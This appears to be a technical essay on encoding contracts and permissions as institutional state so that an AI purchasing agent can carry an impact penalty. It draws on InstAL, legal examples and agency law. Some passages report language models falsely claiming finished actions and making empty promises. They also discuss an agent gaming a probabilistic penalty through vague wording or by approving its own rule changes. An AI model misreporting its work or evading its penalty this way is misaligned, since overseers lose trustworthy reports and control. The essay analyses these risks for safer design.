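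The supplier's positions are recorded automatically, because every commitment names both parties. Third parties are harder to include. Suppose the company buys the chairs for a local school. Sergot distinguishes two meanings of "counterparty": the party that can enforce a duty and the party that benefits from it. Here the company can enforce delivery, but the school benefits. If the tuple records only the company, as creditor, the agent can release the supplier from delivering and the state won't include the school's loss. Adding a field for the beneficiary solves this when the contract names one. The agent usually can't know about the supplier's other customers or what the supplier has promised them, so a reasonable limit is to include anyone the relevant contract or policy mentions.

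There is no natural level of detail for recording duties and permissions. Leaving powers aside, Hohfeld distinguished four relations that can hold between two parties with respect to an act. Sergot reports that the philosopher Stig Kanger's formal analysis expanded these to 26, that Lindahl's produced 35 or, in a more precise version, 127, and that the same logics can generate 255. More agents or more complex acts produce still more. Hohfeld hoped to find a fixed set of basic types, "the lowest common denominators of the law", but Sergot concludes that there is no point in searching for one. He also warns that the finest distinctions may be too precise for anyone to use.

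The record should still include some fine distinctions. In Sergot's example of a car park, the gatekeeper may prevent a banned car from entering but may not remove one that is already inside. An entry that permits the gatekeeper to "see to it that the car is not parked" covers both acts. The purchasing agent might likewise have permission to refuse a delivery at the door but not to send back chairs that the company has already accepted. The designer should split an entry if it covers two acts that the agent could choose between and that would leave someone in noticeably different positions. Splitting entries for any other reason makes the record longer and can inflate a penalty that counts changes.

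The designer also has to decide what happens to a commitment after it ends. Deleting it loses information about how it ended. A company that paid three invoices late would have the same record as one that paid them on time, and a debt that the supplier forgave would look like one that the company settled. The advantages of deletion are that it is tidy and fits the idea that a duty to pay exists only until payment.

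Sometimes the rules determine what the state must record. If a supplier withdraws credit after a second late payment, the state has to include the number of late payments, because if two companies have the same current debts, only the one that has already paid late once would lose credit on its next late payment. Similarly, a sale with a two-year warranty has to stay in the state after the goods are delivered and paid for, because the warranty still applies.

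Beyond that, the choice depends on what the penalty is for. A complete archive allows the penalty to distinguish a kept promise from one that nobody made, and a waived debt from a paid one. But because an archive only grows, an agent that ordered the wrong chairs and lawfully cancelled within the hour could not return the record to its earlier condition. Some deviation measures would therefore penalise the agent for a mistake it had already corrected. A compromise is to keep each ended commitment, with a note of how it ended, for as long as some rule attaches consequences to it, and to keep breaches longer if the company cares about its reputation for paying on time.

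## Writing rules that turn events into institutional facts

A list of commitments, powers and permissions describes the institutional state at one moment. When an email arrives or a deadline passes, a program has to work out which entries to add and remove. To compute an impact penalty, it has to do this for emails the agent is considering as well as those it has sent. Researchers have designed several languages for writing the rules that determine these changes. InstAL, short for institutional action language, suits the purpose because it separates physical events from their institutional meaning and computes the whole next state from a single event. Owen Cliffe developed it at the University of Bath in the 2000s. *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) gives a full definition and extends the language to several institutions at once.

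### Events, fluents and two kinds of rule

An institution in InstAL has five parts:

I = ⟨E, F, G, C, Δ⟩

E is a set of events, and F is a set of fluents, which are statements that events can make true or false. G and C contain the rules, and Δ is the set of fluents that are true at the start.

Exogenous events happen outside the institution, such as the arrival of an email. Institutional events, such as accepting an offer, exist only within it. Violation events signal that somebody has broken a rule. The fluents are of four kinds:

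- **perm(e):** event e can occur without a violation.
- **pow(e):** institutional event e can take effect.
- **obl(e, d, v):** event e must occur before the deadline event d, or violation event v will occur.
- **Domain fluents:** any other facts the rules need, such as that the company has registered an email address with the supplier.

The institutional state is the set of fluents that are true now, and any fluent missing from the set is false. The state has no separate entry for a prohibition, because InstAL treats every event without a permission as forbidden. This keeps the rules short, but the state is the same whether a manager has banned second-hand furniture or never mentioned it.

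An obligation's three slots can't hold all six fields of a commitment, so the remaining information has to go elsewhere. The debtor, creditor and amount can be parameters of the event, as in pay(company, supplier, 8000). The condition becomes part of the rule that creates the obligation, and a release becomes a rule that ends it.

The generation relation G contains the counts-as rules, and the consequence relation C contains the rules that start and end fluents:

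G : X × E → 2^E_inst

C : X × E → 2^F × 2^F

X is the set of conditions on the state, and E_inst is the set of institutional and violation events. Given a condition and an event, G returns the events that the given event counts as, and C returns the set of fluents that it starts and the set that it ends. Designers write these rules with the words "generates", "initiates" and "terminates", usually followed by an "if" clause.

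### How one event produces the next state

The update has two steps. The first collects everything the exogenous event amounts to. It begins with a set containing only that event and repeatedly adds:

- any institutional event that a generation rule derives from an event in the set, provided the rule's condition and the power for the new event both hold;
- any violation event that a generation rule derives in the same way, for which no power is necessary;
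- a violation viol(e) for any event e in the set that lacks a permission;
- the violation v of any current obligation whose deadline is in the set.

The set can only grow and the institution has finitely many events, so the process stops. In the second step, the consequence rules run on every event collected. Call the fluents they start INIT and those they end TERM. InstAL also adds to TERM every obligation whose required event or deadline has occurred. If S is the current state, the next one is

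S′ = (S \ TERM) ∪ INIT

A fluent stays in the state until an event ends it. This answers the frame problem, since the designer never has to specify that ordering chairs leaves the office lease unchanged. If one event both starts and ends a fluent, the formula makes the fluent true afterwards.

An institutional event needs power to take effect. If it has power but lacks permission, it still takes effect and also produces a violation. InstAL's *Guide*, the project's current documentation, instead requires both power and permission before an exogenous event can generate an institutional one, though a note there marks the passage as needing revision. A model that required permission would omit the debt from the unapproved 12,000-euro purchase.

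### The purchase, event by event

These invented rules cover the forty chairs, with the parties and the price left out for brevity:

```
sendAcceptance generates accept if registeredAddress;
accept generates makeContract;
makeContract initiates contract,
    obl(delivery, deliveryDue, lateDelivery);
makeContract terminates pow(accept);
offerLapses terminates pow(accept);

deliver generates delivery if contract;
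delivery initiates delivered;
delivery initiates obl(payment, paymentDue, latePayment)
    if not paid;
pay generates payment if contract;
payment initiates paid;

latePayment initiates missedPayment,
    obl(payment, finalDue, unpaidDebt),
    obl(feePayment, finalDue, unpaidFee);
payFee generates feePayment if missedPayment;
```

At the start, the company has the power to accept. When the acceptance email arrives, the first pass adds "accept" because the address is registered and pow(accept) holds. The second pass adds "makeContract", and the third adds nothing. The consequence rules then start the contract and the supplier's duty to deliver. They also end the power to accept, so a duplicate email would not create an order for another forty chairs.

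The table gives the state after each event. It omits the registered address, the permissions and the powers other than pow(accept), which do not change.

| Event | Events it generates | Fluents true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | pow(accept) |
| sendAcceptance | accept, makeContract | contract; obl(delivery, deliveryDue, lateDelivery) |
| deliver | delivery | contract; delivered; obl(payment, paymentDue, latePayment) |
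| **If the company pays on time:** pay | payment | contract; delivered; paid |
| **If it does not:** paymentDue | latePayment | contract; delivered; missedPayment; obl(payment, finalDue, unpaidDebt); obl(feePayment, finalDue, unpaidFee) |
| pay, after the missed deadline | payment | contract; delivered; missedPayment; paid; obl(feePayment, finalDue, unpaidFee) |

The request for a quote on desks matches no rule, so it doesn't change the state. The two emails that looked nearly identical in the mail system now lead to different states. An acceptance arriving on Saturday also changes nothing, because offerLapses removed pow(accept) on Friday.

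In InstAL, an obligation ends at its deadline whether or not anyone has met it. Without the rule for late payment, the debt of 8,000 euros would disappear from the state on the day the company defaulted, and an impact penalty on outstanding debts would fall even though the company still owed the money. The rule renews the duty to pay the debt, with a later deadline, and adds a duty to pay the 100-euro fee. Late delivery would need a similar rule.

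Violations are events, so the state doesn't record them unless a rule starts a fluent, as the rule for late payment does with missedPayment. Deadlines are also events, and they need permissions in InstAL. If the designer forgets perm(paymentDue), the arrival of the thirtieth day will itself count as a violation.

In practice, a program translates the rules into an answer set program, a kind of logic program for which a solver finds every set of facts that fits the rules. *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016) describes using the result to test rules before deployment, monitor a running system, and tell an agent where a sequence of actions would lead. An impact penalty would mainly need the last of these. Computing the result of one known event is easy, but the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially, so an agent could not explore them all very far ahead.

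### Cancelling a contract under Japanese law

*Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions* (De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) applies InstAL to real statutes. In its example, X agrees to buy a piece of jewellery from Y for 1 million yen, with payment and handover both due on 30 September. X pays, but Y does not hand over the jewellery. X demands it by 14 October, Y still does nothing, and X cancels on 15 October. The question is whether the cancellation is valid.

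Article 541 of the Civil Code, as De Vos and colleagues quote it, lets a party cancel if the other party has not performed, has received a demand to perform within a reasonable period, and has still not performed when that period ends. Under Article 540, a party with the right to cancel does so by declaring it to the other. These rules fit the separation of exogenous from institutional events well, because any buyer can say "I cancel", which is the exogenous event cancel(buyer), but this generates the institutional event cancellation(buyer) only if the buyer has the power to cancel.

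The program has rules for setting up the contract, performing it, sending a reminder, cancelling, and returning what the parties have already handed over. It uses events such as handOverDeadline, rather than dates, to mark the ends of the periods, and something outside the institution has to report these events. De Vos and colleagues ran the whole story through the program. The sale creates a duty for each party, and the buyer's payment ends the buyer's duty. The missed handover produces a violation by the seller, the reminder creates a new duty with a second deadline, and missing that deadline produces another violation. The cancellation then replaces the contract with a cancelled one and obliges the seller to repay the money. De Vos and colleagues conclude that the buyer's cancellation was legal because it produced no violation.

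That is the right answer for these facts, but the model doesn't apply the central condition of Article 541. In the state printed after the first missed deadline, the buyer already has the power and permission to cancel, before any reminder. This happens because both deadlines lead to the same violation event, contractViolationSeller, which gives the buyer the power to cancel. If X had cancelled on 1 October without demanding anything, the program would have accepted it. Giving the first deadline its own violation event, one that doesn't give the buyer the power to cancel, would fix the problem. De Vos and colleagues suggest querying a model for legal loopholes, and a query for whether the buyer can ever cancel without first sending a reminder would find this one.

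Two other differences would affect a penalty. Between the missed handover and the reminder, the printed state contains no duty to hand over the jewellery, for the same reason that the chair debt would have disappeared. The gap is short here, but if a buyer waited a month to complain, the program would apparently treat them as owed nothing during that month. The program also recognises a sale only if the seller already has the goods and the buyer has the money. Article 555, as quoted, requires only two promises, so the program would reject a farmer's sale of next year's harvest.

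People who know the language well made these small mistakes in a short demonstration, which suggests that a designer should test a rule book on cases that ought to fail as well as on the case that prompted it.

### What other formalisms add

**Explicit time.** InstAL orders events but does not measure the time between them. The tendering example in the *Guide* schedules one deadline two steps after a bid, but a step is whatever happens next and could take a minute or a month. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 and from which InstAL partly derives, gives every event a time. Its main rule is roughly

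holdsAt(f, t) ← happens(e, t₀), initiates(e, f, t₀), t₀ < t, not clipped(t₀, f, t)

In the event calculus, a fluent holds at time t if an earlier event started it and nothing in between ended ("clipped") it. Working out "thirty days after delivery" is simple arithmetic. If the warehouse reports on Thursday that the chairs arrived on Monday, the program can insert the delivery at Monday and recalculate what has been true since. With InstAL, it would have to correct the state or rerun from Monday. However, an agent that plans with a Markov model needs a compact present state, which InstAL provides directly and the event calculus has to derive from the history.

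Electronic institutions organise whole marketplaces. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe a Spanish fish market in *Communicating Open Systems*, with separate scenes for delivering fish, registering buyers, holding the auction and paying. Each scene has a protocol that specifies which roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, can say what and when. A network of scenes determines where an agent can go next. Agents act only by sending messages. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because people have played chess by homing pigeon, where the move that counts is the one a player communicates. Their operational semantics specifies the data that a running institution stores and how operations such as speaking or changing roles alter it.

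Designers draw these institutions in an editor called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs them. AMELI places a software "governor" between each outside agent and the institution. The governor blocks any message that the protocol does not allow, so agents cannot break the protocol, whereas in InstAL a forbidden act still happens and produces a violation. A purchasing agent on such a platform would also get a reliable record of valid bids and acceptances. However, the platform cannot govern an ordinary email to a supplier, and most office work does not pass through any mediator.

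**Attempts, prohibitions and amounts.** García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, add an explicit layer of norms to electronic institutions. Their rules match a pattern in the current state and then add facts (⊕) or remove them (⊖). In simplified form, a rule for the chairs would be

utt(accept) ⇝ ⊕ obl(pay) ∧ ⊖ per(accept)

Here "utt" marks a message that the institution has confirmed as legal, and "att" marks a mere attempt. Saturday's late acceptance would appear as an unconfirmed attempt, while InstAL's state would not record it at all. The record could help an auditor, but a penalty that counted every new fact would penalize the agent for an email with no legal effect.

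García-Camino and colleagues also store prohibitions separately from permissions and leave the designer to write the rules that relate them, which avoids InstAL's failure to distinguish unmentioned actions from banned ones. The state can include limits on numbers. In their example of a car sale, it contains a duty to pay at least 1,200 and at most 1,200 at some time after step 13. Rules can add such limits but cannot remove them, so if the supplier agreed to lower the price of the chairs, the designer would have to replace the old duty with a new one instead of editing the amount.

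**Exceptions.** An automatic reply that happens to quote the words "we accept" should probably not bind the company. In InstAL, the designer has to add "if not automaticReply" to the original acceptance rule. Defeasible logic, which Governatori and Rotolo use for their auction rules, lets the designer leave that rule alone and add a stronger one:

r₁: acceptance email ⇒ acceptance

r₂: automatic reply ⇒ no acceptance

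r₂ > r₁

Both rules apply to the automatic reply, and the last line gives priority to the second. Contracts and statutes often have this form, with a general clause followed by pages of exceptions. De Vos and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers consider defeasible logic particularly appropriate for contracts. InstAL can produce the same results, but its rules become harder to compare with the legal text as the "if not" conditions accumulate.

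InstAL's two-step update is the most convenient starting point for an agent that needs to predict the next state after each action. The designer can add dates or amounts. The kind of solver InstAL uses is still in use today. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) connects it to eFLINT, a newer norm language.

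### When two institutions disagree

The purchasing agent is subject to both the supplier's contract and its own company's policy. Suppose payment for the chairs is due on 30 June, but the finance department forbids all payments in the last week of June. If nobody has paid before that week, the agent must either violate the policy by paying or breach the contract by waiting until July.

Li would model the contract and the policy as separate institutions that observe the same events, each with its own state. Suppose that Sᵢ and Sⱼ are their states at the same moment. A weak conflict exists if a fluent that both institutions use is in one state and missing from the other. A strong conflict has the form

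obl(e, d, v) ∈ Sᵢ and perm(e) ∉ Sⱼ

An agent can escape a weak conflict over a permission by not performing the act. In a strong conflict, it will violate one rule or the other. The state can represent a conflict only if each fluent is labelled with its institution. Li added these labels to Cliffe's original language. If the designer merged the two rule books into one state without them, perm(payment) would be either present or absent, even though the rule books disagree.

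Institutions can also affect each other. A bridge institution contains rules that carry events or fluents from one institution to another, and each rule needs its own power. In a tendering example by Padget and colleagues, the deadline for bids in one institution starts the review in the next. In the chair example, makeContract in the contract institution could generate recordSpending in the company's policy, so the policy's budget reflects the 8,000 euros immediately.

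Li's largest legal example simplifies the dispute over Facebook Ireland sharing user data with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency requests data about two users, Bob and Alice, and only Alice consents. Facebook's own rules allow the sharing because they list the NSA as trusted. The US institution obliges Facebook to share Bob's data because he is of interest to surveillance. The EU institution permits sharing only if the recipient protects the data adequately, and nothing in the case shows that the NSA does. The program finds a strong conflict between the US and EU institutions that starts after the first request and lasts until Facebook shares Bob's data, which fulfils the US duty but violates the EU rule.

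The bridge rules produce another conflict that is harder to detect. At the first request, the EU institution ends Facebook's permission to share and the US institution starts it. Because starting a fluent takes priority over ending it, Facebook's next state contains the permission and no sign of the disagreement. Li therefore looks for fluents that appear in both INIT and TERM during the same update. An impact penalty that compares only states would miss such a conflict, so the designer would have to record it as a separate fluent.

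In the printed results, the US surveillance institution also registers an odd violation when Facebook shares Alice's data, although that institution has no interest in Alice. It had never issued a permission for her data, and InstAL treats a missing permission as a ban. An impact measure that penalizes violations would therefore penalize the agent for breaking a rule that nobody made. The simplest remedy is to give each institution initial permissions for everything it is not meant to regulate.

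Once the program has found conflicts, it can propose changes to the rules. Li gives the conflicts as negative examples to an inductive logic programming system, which learns rules from examples and searches for the smallest revision that removes the conflicts. Somebody has to rank the institutions first. If US law ranks above EU law, the revised EU institution permits sharing whenever the data is of interest to surveillance, even without adequate protection. If EU law ranks higher, Facebook's rules and the bridge from US law gain the condition that the recipient must protect the data. Both results are consistent, and the search cannot determine which law ought to prevail. Consistency is also guaranteed only for sequences of events up to a chosen length, because the program does not check longer ones.

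*Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) lets agents that encounter a problem request a rule revision, which a separate oracle has to approve. In one example, a faulty rule penalises whoever enters an empty room first. The learning system proposes an exception that covers every case, which amounts to deleting the rule. That repair is sensible, but an agent under an impact penalty should not be able to approve its own requests, since it could then remove a duty by approving a change to the rule that imposes it.

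## Finding out which institutional facts hold

The InstAL rules for the chairs begin with an event called sendAcceptance, but the message arrives in a mailbox in ordinary English. A program has to classify it as an acceptance before any rule applies. Sometimes there is better evidence, such as a register entry or a signed authorisation, but the most reliable kinds cover only a little of what happens in an office.

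### Registers, mandates and logs

The best source is a register whose entries have legal effect. Where title to land depends on registration, a buyer becomes the owner when the registrar makes the entry, so a program can establish who owns the land by reading the register. A company's purchase ledger is weaker evidence. An entry for 8,000 euros doesn't create the debt, and the bookkeeper may not make it until the invoice arrives, weeks after the agent accepted the offer. A program that relied on the ledger would miss the debts the agent has just caused.

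There is no comparable general register of which AI agents may act for whom. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that would tie each AI system to at least one identified person or company.

Signed payment mandates are the next best source. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that is turning it into a shared standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed document. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

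If the user is absent, the agent works from an open mandate that limits what it may buy. An example mandate in AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows one pair of gold trainers from one shop and expires after an hour. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that transaction. The merchant's software checks the closed mandate against the open mandate's limits, treats any limit it doesn't recognise as a failure, and returns a signed receipt whether it accepts or refuses.

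These documents fit the institutional record well. An open mandate is an explicit permission with conditions and an expiry time. A receipt for a successful checkout is good evidence of a purchase, while a receipt for a refused one shows only an attempt. A manager's signature proves that the manager approved the chairs, but it doesn't prove that the company had given the manager power to approve them. The mandates also don't show whether the chairs arrived. EMVCo, the technical body for payment-card specifications, has released a draft framework that, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), would let companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised. Neither scheme helps with a supplier that takes orders by ordinary email.

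For those orders the agent has its tool-call log, which might show that the agent sent a certain text at 10:04 and that the mail server accepted it. This is strong evidence of the brute fact that the text was sent, but no evidence of the text's legal status. The log is still better evidence than the agent's own account. When Tang and colleagues gave small language models a memory tool, the models falsely claimed to have completed an action in 10.4% of responses, typically by saying that a preference "has been saved" when they had not called the tool. The log has to include the details of each call, because an order for four hundred chairs uses the same tool as an order for forty. It should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

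### Detecting promises in text

A language model has to interpret whatever the structured sources leave out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang et al., October 2026) gives some idea of how well models do this. An empty commitment is a chatbot's promise to act later that nothing in its tools or runtime can carry out, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes to it.

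Just over half of the study's 293 requests came from hand-written templates, and most of the others came from voice-assistant commands. The researchers also searched real chat logs, but none of the candidate requests they found there passed review, because people in those logs almost never asked a chatbot to act later.

The study counted empty promises and false reports of finished actions as failures. It also counted a response as a failure if it promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it. The table gives the pooled results for the four small open-weight models when they had no explicit information about their runtime.

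| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same tools plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same tools plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| The same tools plus tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

In the setup with no tools, empty promises accounted for 37.2 percentage points of the failure rate and false reports for the other 8.7. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, kept its failure rate in this setup to 4.4%, mostly by declining requests or telling users how to get the result themselves. It also judged the responses, including its own.

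A short statement of what the runtime could do reduced the small models' failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite any that were flagged worked better, reducing failures without tools by 42.5 percentage points. A purchasing agent could check its drafts the same way, since a promise it deletes before sending creates no obligation to record.

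The automatic checker matters most for filling the institutional record. It extracts the promises using a language model that isn't told which tools are available. It then applies fixed rules to determine whether those tools could fulfil each promise, uses a language model for unclear cases, and assesses the reply as a whole with a separate prompt. Tang and colleagues compared the results with 400 human labels on 300 responses. Cohen's kappa for agreement on the outcome was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 between two human annotators. The checker caught 92% of the failures that the annotators marked, but 31% of the failures it flagged were false alarms. Removing all such false alarms without adding any missed failures still leaves the small models' failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more.

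The checker did much worse on ordinary conversation. Tang and colleagues ran it on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, and reviewers confirmed only 7 of the 49 statements they checked that it had flagged as empty promises. Most of the rest were lines in stories, emails or role-play that users had asked for, or descriptions of what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. An office mailbox is probably closer to these logs than to the benchmark, because it contains many quoted messages, drafts and polite phrases.

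The study's annotators judged whether a reply contained a promise and whether the chatbot had the tools to keep it, but not whether the reply would legally bind anyone. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a promise but rarely a contract, whereas "Agreed" can complete a contract without mentioning any future action. A company might also owe a customer a callback that its chatbot had no means of arranging. The study also excludes text that a model drafts on its user's behalf, which is the kind that could commit a purchasing agent's company.

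### Whether the agent's message binds the company

Suppose the email plainly accepts the offer and the program reads it correctly. Whether the email binds the company is a separate legal question. If a human employee had sent it, the answer would depend on two kinds of authority.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent can reasonably understand as part of the task. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to send a document overnight for up to 100 dollars, without naming a courier. An agent who chose a 95-dollar courier over a 75-dollar postal service would probably be within that authority, but one who spent 150 dollars would exceed it and might have to pay the extra 50.

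Apparent authority protects the other party by binding the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led that party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The unapproved 12,000-euro purchase would probably bind the company under this rule, because the company registered the agent's address with the supplier and never mentioned the spending limit.

It is unclear how much of this applies to software. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable, which doesn't work on a program. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, goes further. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and not as the legal agent of either. A court that agreed might treat the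 acceptance as the company's own message, sent with a tool.

The two approaches could lead to different results. If the supplier knew about the spending limit, it could hardly claim apparent authority for a 12,000-euro order. If the email were the company's own message, the company might have to rely on the law of mistake instead.

The decided cases help only a little. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had promised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Blycha and colleagues note that the Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, so the case does not settle when a chatbot can make a contract. In the United States, a federal appeals court held that a person who directs an AI agent to a password-protected website is the one responsible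 for accessing it, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). Both decisions hold a person or company responsible for what the software did, which makes it more likely that an agent's emails will bind its principal, but neither decides the case of the chairs.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that might buy data and negotiate licences for a start-up despite having no legal personality. Such an agent can't be the debtor in a commitment, so if the law doesn't attribute its act to someone else, there may be no commitment.

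Developers acknowledge the uncertainty too. An earlier version of the AP2 specification listed the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network as parties who might be accountable for a mistaken purchase. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. Better protocols will help with identity, but Blycha and colleagues argue that a protocol can show technical authorisation without showing whether anyone validly granted legal authority.

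### Recording a probability

It is better to record a probability than a yes-or-no entry, which would require the program to guess the answer to these questions and then treat its guess as certain. Suppose the agent is about to send the supplier this message: "Forty chairs at 8,000 works for us, let's get this moving." A language model estimates a 60% chance that this is an acceptance and not further negotiation. The company's lawyer thinks an acceptance from the agent would have a 50% chance of binding the company. The chance of a contract is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

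Let D be the penalty for definitely signing the contract, whatever size the deviation measure gives it, and suppose that an email with no legal effect has no penalty. The expected penalty for sending the message is

0.3 × D + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3D

If D is 10 points, the agent loses 3 points for the email. The 60% and the 50% should stay separate in the record, because different evidence changes them. A reply from the supplier that begins "Thank you for your order" makes it more likely that the parties understood the message as an acceptance. A court ruling on AI agents would change the 50% for every email the agent has sent.

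The program should calculate the penalty for each possible state and then average the penalties. Averaging the states first can give a different answer. Here, a 30% chance of an 8,000-euro debt gives an average debt of 2,400 euros, so a measure that ignores debts below 5,000 euros would assign no penalty to the averaged state.

Institutional facts also come in groups. The contract, the company's duty to pay and the supplier's duty to deliver all exist or none of them do. If the record gave each a separate probability of 0.3 and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be 2.7% instead of 30%, and most of the probability would fall on impossible combinations, such as a duty to deliver without a contract. It is safer to assign the probability to the uncertain event and run the institution's rules once for each possible outcome. Ten independent uncertain emails would produce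 up to 1,024 states, which is manageable, but an agent with many more would need to drop unlikely states or use a random sample.

The probabilities need checking against cases like the ones the agent handles. In Tang and colleagues' work, the checker's flags were right 69% of the time on the benchmark sample and about 14% of the time in the chat logs, although the two figures measure slightly different things. A company that used the benchmark figure for its own mailbox could greatly overestimate its duties. Legal probabilities are harder to check because most disputes never reach a court, so lawyers' estimates may be the best evidence available.

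A penalty based on probabilities also gives the agent a reason to write vaguely. A lower penalty is fair if a vague email is less likely to bind the company, but not if the email only confuses the model that reads it. That model should therefore be separate from the agent, and designers should test it on messages written to mislead it.

### When the average hides a large duty

Suppose the agent is also about to accept a supplier's standard terms. One clause might make the company guarantee another firm's debt of 2 million euros. The lawyer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the clause is binding. The company has reserves of 500,000 euros, so the guarantee could ruin it.

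| | Email about the chairs | Guarantee clause |
|---|---|---|
| Debt if binding | €8,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Chance that it is binding | 30% | 0.1% |
| Average debt | €2,400 | €2,000 |
| Average debt in the worst 1% of outcomes | €8,000 | €200,000 |

If the penalty is proportional to the debt, the guarantee gets a smaller expected penalty than the chairs. This understates the guarantee's harm, because a debt of 2 million euros is much more than 250 times as bad for this company as a debt of 8,000. A designer could correct this by making the penalty rise faster than the debt, while still averaging over all outcomes. Alternatively, the designer could base the penalty on the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, which would give the guarantee a much larger penalty than the chairs.

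A similar problem arises when many small duties depend on the same legal question. Suppose the agent sends twenty emails like the one about the chairs to different suppliers, and each has a 30% chance of binding the company. On average, six would. If the chances are independent, it is almost impossible for all twenty to be binding. But if they all depend on whether an AI agent can bind the company at all, there is a 30% chance that the company owes 160,000 euros for eight hundred chairs. The average debt is 48,000 euros in both cases, so a proportional penalty can't distinguish the two cases.

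Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. If a designer checked 400 similar clauses and found that none was binding, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the average debt from the guarantee would be 15,000 euros instead of 2,000. For duties that could ruin the company, requiring a person's approval whenever the chance is not negligible is more sensible than relying on the agent's estimate of how small it is.

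## Combining the institutional record with the agent's decision model

To predict what each action would do to contracts and permissions, the designer has to build the institutional record into the Markov decision process that the agent plans with. The agent's state becomes a joint state (s, i), where s is the ordinary state, such as the contents of the mailbox and the warehouse, and i is the institutional state.

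### One step of the joint state

The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves from s to s′. A program works out which event e this change amounts to, such as the arrival of an acceptance email, and passes e to the institution's rules. The rules then fix the next institutional state. If U stands for InstAL's two-step update,

i′ = U(i, e)

P(s′, i′ | s, i, a) = P(s′ | s, i, a) if i′ = U(i, e), and 0 otherwise

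The environment is the only source of chance. The agent may not know whether its email will arrive before the offer lapses, but once the email arrives, the rules allow only one result.

The environment's probabilities depend on i as well as on s, because a supplier with a contract is far more likely to send a lorry than one without. The program also has to carry i from step to step, since it could not recover the contract from s if the agent deleted its acceptance email.

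When an agent takes one step a day, several events may fall within the same step, and the program should run U on each in the order they happened. If the acceptance arrived on Friday morning and the offer lapsed that night, a program that processed the lapse first would wrongly record no contract. The agent may also be unsure about i, as with the email that had a 30% chance of making a contract. It then has to plan with a probability for each possible joint state, which is much harder than planning from a known one. Asking the supplier to confirm the order may be easier.

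### Deadlines and past events

A badly recorded deadline can stop the joint state from being Markov. Suppose i records that the company owes payment but not when the payment is due. The joint state is then the same on the tenth day after delivery as on the thirtieth. Waiting another day causes a breach on the thirtieth day but not on the tenth, yet the model has to assign the same probability of a breach on both days.

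The designer can fix this by storing today's date in s and the due date in i, or by storing a countdown. A simpler approximation has no clock, and the deadline arrives at random with a 1 in 30 chance each day. The average wait is correct, but the deadline has a 29% chance of arriving within the first ten days, and the agent can never learn that it is safe to pay on day 29.

A clock that is too coarse also causes mistakes. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trained a simulated taxi whose state gave the time only in blocks of five steps. In the morning, the taxi was out of service and had no exemption from the ban on stopping in the road. It scored 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other two because its state did not show that the morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

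Checking rules about order or repetition also requires some memory. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) trained a simulated robot to buy batteries in a shop, where one norm required it to pick up the goods before paying. The program that checked the norms therefore kept a history, which it could compress by storing the intervals over which each variable stayed constant instead of a value for every step. The robot's inputs also included flags for the behaviours it had already carried out.

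Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that if the value of an outcome depends on the whole course of events rather than on rewards collected step by step, a system might need unbounded memory to track which course it is on. Commercial rules rarely require this. If a supplier withdraws credit after a second late payment, the agent needs only a counter that stops at two.

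### How quickly the states multiply

Each yes-or-no fluent can double the number of states. With n independent fluents, the joint model has up to |S| · 2ⁿ states, where |S| is the number of ordinary states. Twenty such fluents can multiply the number of states by just over a million.

However, fluents from the same contract are far from independent. The rules for the forty chairs use nine fluents that can change, which allows 512 combinations. Most can never occur, such as those with a duty to pay the late fee but no missed payment. If the chairs arrive only once, only 13 of the 512 are reachable. A program can find them by starting from the initial state and applying the rules to every possible event. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can generate states as it needs them.

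This helps much less when the company has many contracts. Ten separate contracts with 13 states each have about 138 billion combinations, even without countdowns, so the designer has to compromise.

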